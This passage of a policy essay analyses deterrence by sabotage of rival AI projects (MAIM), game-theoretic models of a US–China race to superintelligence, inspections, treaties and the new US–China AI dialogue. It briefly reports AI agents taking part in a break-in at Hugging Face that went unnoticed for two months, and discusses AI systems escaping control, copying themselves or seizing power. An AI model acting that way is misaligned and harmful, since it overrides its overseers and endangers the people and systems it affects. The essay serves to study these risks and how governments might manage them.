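Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. This is one analyst's judgement, and the second and third claims are not fully independent because, as Delaney points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Still, a 25% chance of the two countries ending up in this position would justify planning for it.

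### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because either could retaliate with its surviving weapons. The resemblance is loose, because a state under MAIM doesn't wait to be attacked before striking. It attacks first, to stop a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The means of retaliation would probably survive and work. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks an obvious line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding,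 and they are unsure whether sabotage would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these features matter only for retaliation. Sabotage can deter without attribution, because a builder loses its data centre whether or not it learns who was responsible. They also argue that MAIM would have to hold only for some years, until states could agree on something more dependable, whereas MAD has had to hold for generations.

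That answers part of the criticism, but MAIM is a weaker deterrent than MAD because a state that starts a nuclear war loses its cities, while one that starts a doomed AI project mainly loses the project. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr make this objection in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses about as much by halting its project voluntarily as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

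Suppose that the builder also values its present situation at 0.7, has an 80% chance of keeping control, and faces a 50% chance of successful sabotage. Going ahead is worth

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75,

so the builder goes ahead unless it expects the wasted money and other damage to cost it more than 0.05. If its chance of keeping control were 40%, it would have stayed out even with no saboteurs, because success would be worth only 0.4. The threat of losing the project shrinks the builder's expected gain but doesn't turn it into a loss. Some further penalty has to do that.

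Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A determined builder would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If rivals tied their threats to especially risky methods, such as a fully automated research loop, the builder might choose a slower and safer method. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know that warnings would not stop it.

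*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a distinction from deterrence theory to explain why threatening a further penalty is a problem. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the state in some other way, even if the project succeeds. Denial usually carries less risk of escalation. But superintelligence might bring permanent dominance, and the prospect of delay may not deter a government that badly wants such dominance. Rivals would then have to threaten punishment, which would bring them closer to an ordinary war.

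### Whether rivals could see the project coming

A rival that wants to sabotage a project needs to know where it is and whether it has got far enough to justify acting now. Finding the project should be fairly easy today. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres so big and hot that builders can't easily put them underground. Wildeford and Delaney warn that projects may become harder to find if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites or conceal large ones.

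Rivals can learn little about what an AI can do from a satellite photograph of its data centre. MIRI notes that even developers have struggled to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. A model can also improve a great deal after its main training, when people give it better tools or further instruction. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from intercepted messages and the remarks of engineers who may be boasting. Even with full access to its own agents' messages, OpenAI didn't grasp for about two months what they were doing before the Hugging Face break-in.

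AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is named for this difficulty, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, among others, warns that a sudden jump in capability could catch states off guard. Delaney thinks such a jump would be surprising, since progress has been fairly steady, and expects China to follow American work closely. He is less confident that China would foresee the consequences. Spies can steal a training plan, but they can't learn from a laboratory's documents how the finished system will affect the balance of power.

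Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state that needs inspections to tell whether a project has crossed a line can't credibly threaten to attack when one does. It could instead threaten targets it can see, but that would mean attacking harmless AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI, to force the other state to accept inspections.

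Poor information could lead a rival to miss a dangerous project or to attack an ordinary one. Rehman and colleagues worry about the second mistake, a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but say that any race to superintelligence would create it, with or without a theory of deterrence. That seems right, but it doesn't help a government that must quickly decide whether a new facility is a threat.

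### Where the line would be

Hendrycks and Khoja, who advocate MAIM, suggest a fairly specific line for disruption. They say it would clearly be warranted if thousands of AI systems in a rival state were designing their successors without human researchers. They agree that a line drawn at "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

A country can approach a fully automated research loop in small steps. AI writes some of the code, then most of it, then chooses some of the experiments. Companies have already taken some of these steps, and rivals accepted them as normal business. Strategists call this salami slicing. Suppose that each of twenty steps would lower a rival's prospects by 0.02 on the scale, and that attacking would lower them by 0.2. No single step would be worth an attack, but all twenty together would lower the rival's prospects by 0.4, twice as much as attacking would. A far-sighted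 rival would add up the steps in advance, but it would then have to explain to its own people and to the world why it was attacking over one small step.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no state has tested the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO hasn't said exactly what a jet must do before someone shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its jets would never be shot down.

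These comparisons support MAIM less than they seem to. A pilot knows when he has entered foreign airspace, and a government knows when it has switched off another country's power grid, but an AI company improving its coding assistant may not know that it has done anything provocative. Wildeford and Delaney also observe that, under current norms, training AI is acceptable and firing missiles at data centres is not. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could change once security officials understand the stakes, and they note how absurd MAD would have sounded in 1930. They may be right, but MAD came to seem sensible only after two cities had been bombed and people had lived with fear for several years.

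MIRI argues that a research loop might move so fast that nobody could identify it and respond before it produced something decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years between the start of a loop and superintelligence. If it takes a year, a rival could watch for a while, issue warnings and begin with mild measures. If it takes three weeks, the rival would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence, or skip most of the milder measures. MIRI therefore wants the line drawn much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could monitor that line more easily, but states would have to give up some of AI's benefits to respect it.

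### How much delay sabotage could buy

An attack on an AI project would probably only delay it. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Physical damage takes longer to repair, but it is hard to inflict widely. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and became public in 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Chips spread over many sites, under different owners, would be harder still to hit all at once.

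Abecassis has also watched war games in which players representing the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he hasn't yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small and that players can't discover how fragile a real supply chain is.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a project to build superintelligence would be very fragile. They say a powerful state could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that protecting the project against every kind of interference would cost so much that the builder would fall behind. Delaney adds that a rival might only need to make the builder doubt its own model. An army that suspected tampering would hesitate to use the model for military work, and without that use the model would give the builder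 much less of an advantage.

How long a delay a rival needs depends on how far behind it is. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay might be enough for a country that close to catch up. It would be of little use to Russia, which has no comparable programme. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such a state might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models.

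If each attack causes only a short delay, the rival has to keep attacking. Suppose each attack delays the project by three months and carries an independent 5% risk of starting a war. A two-year delay then takes eight attacks, and the chance of getting through all eight without a war is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A delay is also more valuable if people use it for, say, safety research or negotiation, and two years of mutual sabotage would be a poor setting for either.

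The builder can make sabotage less likely to succeed by protecting its project. In the worked example, lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the greatest loss the rival should accept to attempt sabotage from 0.23 to about 0.05, so the rival would probably give up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, and draws on the Cold War measures that steadied the superpower rivalry. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version in which the United States would also conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this version risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

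Hendrycks and Khoja worry about the period before the protection is finished. A rival that sees a data centre being covered in concrete can attack this year with a 50% chance of success or next year with a 10% chance, and it may take the construction as proof of a bid for dominance. Both arguments are sound, and they favour different policies. Building resilience early, while nobody thinks superintelligence is close, is much less provocative than doing the same work during an intelligence explosion.

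### Whether the conflict would stay limited

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a MAIM attack could lead to something far worse than the loss of a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If the Americans knew that, the threat of sabotage would lose most of its force, and nuclear deterrence would protect the American project.

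Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite, among others, a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. But they add that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that an intelligence explosion was under way.

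The worked example gives an idea of how large that risk could be. We can score nuclear war as 0, the same as losing control, and ignore every other downside of attacking. With *p* at 0.8, waiting is worth 0.24. An attack that didn't start a nuclear war would be worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.47. The rival should attack as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 1 − 0.24 / 0.47, or about 49%. At *p* = 0.4 the limit is 71%.

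Those limits would seem insane to most people and are a good reason to doubt the numbers behind them. A government would have to be very sure that a foreign AI project was about to more than halve the value of its future, and no government has ever had evidence like that. But leaders have knowingly accepted large risks. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

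Critics and defenders of MAIM also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that stopping it is self-defence. A builder that believed it was developing medicines and software would reject this, and would respond according to who it thought had started the fight. Its voters might also influence that response. Wildeford and Delaney expect that opponents could portray any American concession to a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail, even if it served American interests.

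The escalation ladder is supposed to keep such a conflict small, but both its lower and upper steps have weaknesses. Spying and cyberattacks are so common that neither side is likely to go to war over them, but that may also keep them from convincing the builder that its rival is serious. Physical strikes would convince it but might start a war. Delaney notes that striking data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A Taiwan crisis makes attacks on AI more likely, and an AI race makes such a crisis more dangerous because of the island's chip factories.

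In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wants to replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept restraint unless somebody could detect and punish violations, so they see deterrence as a path to agreement rather than an alternative to it.

### The American debate over China's bomb

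The United States has faced a similar choice before. In the early 1960s it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, but American intelligence knew that China was working on a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American military planners also examined options from sabotage to air attack, and officials discussed using commandos from Taiwan.

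A 1964 State Department study argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. It concluded that China's first weapons would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. It also found that an attack would probably miss some of the facilities, so even a successful one might delay China's first test by only a few years. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first device on 16 October.

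American intelligence was good at finding sites but worse at interpreting them. That August, analysts estimated that the test would probably not happen before the end of the year. They expected the device to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant that they thought wasn't yet producing enough. A bomb test is also much easier to recognize than anything an AI laboratory does.

The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on the border. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Americans discouraged the idea, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

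These cases show that powerful states can hold back from a preventive attack even against a much weaker enemy. They are less reassuring about superintelligence, because the United States had little to lose by waiting. China's bomb did not weaken America's own deterrent. If it lowered the American position from 0.7 to 0.65 on the scale, an attack with an even chance of success would have been worthwhile only if the harm from attacking was below 0.025, about a ninth of the 0.23 in the earlier example. Washington's restraint is good evidence that governments won't start a war over a moderate loss, but we can infer little from it about what they would do if they expected to become helpless.

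In another respect, an attack on AI would be harder to justify than an attack on China's nuclear programme would have been in 1964. China could not strike American cities then, but it can now. The clearest cases of states bombing a nuclear programme were also attacks on states without nuclear weapons, such as Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

### What governments have said and done since 2025

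Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the continuing American effort to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which shows that governments still use preventive force against a technology they fear. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strikes leave open the hardest question about MAIM, which is whether a state would attack a rival that does. The strikes also followed more than two decades of argument, inspections and sanctions over a danger that everyone understood, and superintelligence has no such history.

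The great powers have behaved much more mildly towards each other's AI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, which might alarm a rival. But it has also loosened export controls, including those on Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, which the company may now ship to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

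Reports from late 2025 describe a Chinese plan to lead the world on AI regulation and the first signs of Chinese interest in superintelligence. Growing interest could make Beijing quicker to see an American project as a threat, which would bring the first premise of MAIM closer to being true, but it could equally lead China to race for superintelligence itself.

All this counts against the claim that MAIM already describes how states behave. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, we don't see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. The simplest answer, and the one Rendall and colleagues would expect, is that governments don't yet take superintelligence seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, saying that many American security analysts already know the argument and that we should assume Chinese analysts do too. But even if analysts know the argument, a president may not be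 willing to act on it.

Rivals may also have carried out sabotage in secret. Successful covert sabotage would look to outsiders like the software faults and late deliveries that AI companies have anyway. The absence of public evidence is therefore strong evidence against open attacks and threats, but only weak evidence against the covert actions lowest on the escalation ladder.

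## Whether the shared danger gives states reason to hold back together

States could also avoid the danger by agreeing that nobody will build superintelligence. This would protect each state from its own project as well as its rival's. The usual objection is that each state would do better still by secretly breaking the agreement. That depends largely on *p*, the chance that a state that broke it would keep control of what it built.

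### Two games

People who call AI an arms race usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, a game Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. In the AI version, each state races because it does better by racing, whether or not its rival races.

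In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first, the reverse of the usual order.) A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since it gets 10 rather than 2, but if it expects its rival to race, it should race too, since it gets 1 rather than 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice even if there is only a one in eight chance that the other side will hold back.

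Despite their title, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that either game is possible. In their RAND model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects precautions. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the added risk of disaster. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected reward by

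(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

and costs it *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. With a cost of 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, each prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it.

"Cooperation" means something weaker in the RAND model than in Katzke and Futerman's paper. Katzke and Futerman want neither state to build superintelligence. The RAND model assumes that one of the countries will certainly build AGI, so the most they can agree on is to build it carefully. One would still come first, and the other would still have to worry about what the winner did with its lead.

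### How beliefs about control change the game

The scale from earlier sections shows how *p* can decide which game two states are in. Suppose each values joint restraint at 0.7 and a world run by the other's controlled system at 0.3, and that if both race, each is equally likely to win. A state that races alone gets *p*, and one that holds back alone gets 0.3 × *p*. If both race, each gets

0.5 × *p* × 1 + 0.5 × *p* × 0.3 = 0.65 × *p*.

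| What the two states do | Value to a state when *p* is 0.8 | Value to a state when *p* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| It races alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both race | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| It holds back alone | 0.24 | 0.18 |

When *p* is 0.8, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives a state 0.8 instead of 0.7 if the rival holds back, and 0.52 instead of 0.24 if the rival races. So both states race and get 0.52, though each would get 0.7 if both held back. When *p* is 0.6, a state still does better to race if its rival races, but it does better to hold back if its rival does, because racing alone gives only 0.6 instead of 0.7.

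The switch comes where *p* equals the value of joint restraint, here 0.7, regardless of the value of losing the race, *r*. Many people argue that the United States must race because a Chinese victory would be terrible, but that is a reason to race only if China is racing too.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same result by comparing how bad a disaster would be with how good winning would be, both measured from the present. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. On the scale used here, such a state values the present at 0.9. The post adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable. But a government unhappy with the present, perhaps because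 it is losing ground, might value it at 0.5. It would then want to race alone whenever it thought it had a better than even chance of keeping control.

These sums count only the risk from the winner's system. If the loser also finishes its system, and either one can cause a disaster by escaping, two racers are safe only if both keep control. The value of a race falls to 0.65 × *p*², while holding back alone is still worth 0.3 × *p*. If *p* is below about 0.46, racing is worse than holding back even when the rival races, so a state that was worried enough would stop whatever its rival did. This result holds only if the winner lets the loser finish, which a state with a strategic monopoly probably wouldn't do.

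*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when the game includes shared risks that accumulate during a race, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

### Why an agreement could still fail

A trust dilemma can still end in a race. With *p* at 0.6, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. With *p* at 0.3, a 21% chance is enough, because racing alone would be much worse than restraint. So the more states fear losing control, the less they need to trust each other in order to hold back.

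In Katzke and Futerman's example of the problem, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision without making anybody's AI safer.

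States may also disagree about *p*. If Washington puts it at 0.8 and Beijing at 0.6, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would have kept an agreement, but it will race too once it sees that Washington won't keep one. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out.

Pride could have the same effect as disagreement. Suppose each government gives its own engineers an 80% chance of keeping control and the other side's engineers only 40%. Both then value racing alone at 0.8, so both race. If the true figure is 0.6 for each, they have given up an outcome worth 0.7 for one worth 0.39. Using a single value of *p* also leaves out a temptation to cheat. A state racing alone would have more time for precautions than one in a close contest, so it could reasonably expect a better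 chance of keeping control.

A lead makes restraint harder for the leader, which has more to lose if it holds back and the other side cheats. If the United States would win a race 80% of the time and *p* is 0.6, it should hold back only if it is at least 77% confident that China will too, whereas China needs only 46% confidence in the United States. By contrast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the two countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". He may be right about starting a conversation, since a government that feels secure can talk without looking weak, but the leader would give up more by agreeing to stop.

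An agreement may also become harder to keep as AGI gets closer. Rivals that meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by threatening to end it after any betrayal. Abraham and colleagues point out that this threat stops working once AGI exists, because the race is then over. In one version of their model, countries also benefit from AI in every round before AGI arrives. Suppose that, in the example where *c* was 1, a careful country gains 0.25 more per round than one that accelerates, perhaps because it has fewer accidents. Cooperation then lasts only while the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below 20%. A treaty that works when AGI seems decades away could therefore break down when AGI seems close and the treaty is most needed.

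### Checking that the other side has stopped

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, inspections can support an agreement if states caught cheating are penalized. With *p* at 0.8, a state gains 0.1 by racing alone. If inspectors would catch it half the time, a penalty worth more than 0.2 would remove the temptation. In a trust dilemma, inspections mainly need to reassure each side that the other has stopped.

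Inspections are difficult because they reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, in which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state must be open enough to prove it is keeping its word but not so open that it exposes secrets an enemy could use. An inspector who checks a data centre for forbidden training might also learn which military systems it runs. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and it isn't closely integrated into the rest of the economy.

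Ordinary AI fails both tests, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a general treaty on AI to succeed. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence. At present, building it would probably require the largest data centres, which are visible by satellite, and no economy depends on it yet because it doesn't exist. States could expose fewer secrets by keeping their largest training sites separate from the computers that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could make up for the limits of satellite monitoring.

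They are probably too optimistic about telling the two kinds of project apart. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell coding assistants, and they use the same data centres for both. Satellite photographs can't show which kind of work is going on inside, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which would also reveal a lot about the company's business.

Better algorithms would make inspection harder every year. Suppose that building a superintelligence takes 100,000 advanced chips today and that the number falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it would take about 410, which could fit in an ordinary office building. An agreement based on counting chips would have to keep lowering its limits until they restricted universities and hospitals. Katzke and Futerman concede that algorithms that need less computing power, or training spread over many sites,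 could weaken their case. So inspections would probably work for a while, perhaps for many years, but not permanently.

People also disagree about how much force an agreement would need. In *Time* magazine in 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think such force would rarely be necessary, because a state that understood the danger wouldn't want to build superintelligence unless others were building it. But their argument holds only if every capable government puts *p* below the value it gives to restraint. Even one leader with unusual faith in his engineers would make enforcement necessary.

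### Moratoria and treaties

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Supporters of a moratorium want states to stop developing AI either now or when tests show that it has acquired dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that armed forces want exactly those abilities, that each side would keep working because it suspected the other of doing so in secret, and that a treaty with no threat of force behind it wouldn't hold.

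Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case of adversaries restraining themselves because of a shared danger. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

Their point about hacking is less convincing against a narrower agreement, because states could ban a fully automated research loop and still build cyberweapons. An army may want better ways to break into enemy networks without wanting an AI system that might escape from its own networks. Katzke and Futerman propose leaving military drones, hacking tools and systems that could design biological weapons to separate treaties.

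The objection about secrecy is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and colleagues' own plan. Deterrence by sabotage works only if states can find each other's projects and judge how advanced they are. States that can do this can also check whether a rival has stopped, and if they can't do it, deterrence has much the same problem as a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is strongest on enforcement.

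Most proposals now go further than a voluntary promise. Rendall and colleagues list many, including calls for international limits on superintelligence or a worldwide pause in frontier development. Among these calls are *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, and *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. Other writers want an international agency to regulate superintelligence, as three of OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, or a single international project with a monopoly on advanced research. Rendall and colleagues warn that these institutions would face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy after the Second World War.

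A joint project would end the race, but the states could still lose control of the superintelligence. If a state values a share in a controlled superintelligence at 0.8 and joint restraint at 0.7, the project is worth 0.8 × *p* to it, where *p* is the probability of keeping control. The project is then better than restraint only if *p* is above about 0.88. States that thought control likely but not nearly certain would do better under joint restraint.

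A country could also outlaw superintelligence on its own territory. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. A national ban would be what Katzke and Futerman call a commitment device, because repealing a law takes longer and attracts more attention than breaking a promise. If *p* is 0.6, an American ban that China trusted would give China good reason to hold back too, but if *p* is 0.8, it would let China race alone, leaving the United States with 0.24. A ban that applied only while other leading AI powers had one would avoid this, though Congress would have to decide whether China's ban was real. Britain is unlikely to build superintelligence first, so it would risk much less by banning it, but its ban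 would do less to reassure other states.

Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. American voters may already be more worried than their government. The philosophy teacher's post cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The teacher used an AI agent to find these figures, so they need checking, but the gap is very large.

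### Sharing safety research

Rendall and colleagues think that joint work on safety could succeed even if every attempt to limit AI fails. Such work would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. One state could even do this alone by publishing what it learns. As a precedent, they cite the permissive action link, a lock that hinders unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because a stolen or misused Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues also suggest bringing more Chinese experts into international meetings on AI safety.

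The comparison to locks on bombs holds for research that only prevents accidents, such as a better way to detect an AI copying itself to another computer. It is weaker for alignment research as a whole, because a method that makes an AI reliably follow instructions also makes it a better product and a better weapon, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A government might hesitate to share such a method with a rival, and the company that invented it might hesitate even more.

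Rendall and colleagues say that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control. That is nearly always true, except for a state that fears its enemy's rule more than an uncontrolled AI. How much a state gains from making its rival's AI safer depends on how it expects the rival to behave. If sharing safety research raises the rival's chance of keeping control from 0.5 to 0.7, a state with *r* at 0.3 gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and a state with *r* at 0.9 gains 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. So the United States would have more reason to share its research with Britain than with China, even though China is more likely to build a rival system.

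Better safety research could also undermine an agreement. In the worked example, restraint is stable when *p* is 0.6. If shared research raised *p* to 0.8, each side would be tempted to race, and both could end up with 0.52 instead of 0.7. But if they were already racing, the same research would raise the value of racing for each side from 0.39 to 0.52. Sharing is therefore clearly worthwhile when there is no agreement, but under an agreement states would want to combine it with stronger inspections.

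### Whether China is racing

An American government deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether China would do the same. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story of such a race was mostly made in America. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about getting AI into wide use than about having the most advanced models. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this evidence because it sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI.

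A country with these priorities would lose less by giving up superintelligence. If ordinary AI gives China most of what it wants, it might value joint restraint at 0.8 instead of 0.7. It would then prefer to hold back alongside the United States at any *p* below 0.8.

China's public caution is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of what it would do with a lead. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the goal. Company ambitions matter even if the government doesn't share them, because the American race is also mostly between companies and Beijing could take over a promising project. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A country that is behind also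 has a reason to favour restraint whatever its real aims, and it might lose interest once it had caught up.

Chinese official texts do treat loss of control as a serious risk. In a safety framework published in September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi has since mentioned loss of control in a speech, according to the philosophy teacher's post, though the teacher, a self-described layperson on China, isn't sure what to make of it. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), China stressed human oversight of advanced systems before its September summit with the United States.

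These texts show that Chinese officials know the argument and are willing to repeat it, but they don't show what value China's leaders assign to *p*. The word "controllable" in Chinese policy can also refer to the party's control over what an AI tells people, which a government could pursue without worrying about superintelligence.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would establish a protocol on AI safety. When Xi visited the United States in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Arab48 reports that Bessent said before that summit that officials had discussed rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

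The American name, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to use the term. But the Chinese version of the announcement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions. Neither version commits either country to limit what it builds.

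The incident channel addresses the more immediate risk that a country attacked by a runaway AI might blame a rival government. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

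In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue had been established and the two countries were setting up the channel. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, also quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be a modest form of the safety cooperation Rendall and colleagues recommend.

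McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, an agreement to stop building more powerful AI is a long way off. But an honest incident channel could still change both governments' incentives by changing what they believe. Each would learn how often the other's systems escaped control, and both might lower their estimates of *p*. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires this kind of common knowledge of the risks. But reporting an accident also reveals a weakness, and perhaps how advanced a government's AI is, so Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information sent through it.
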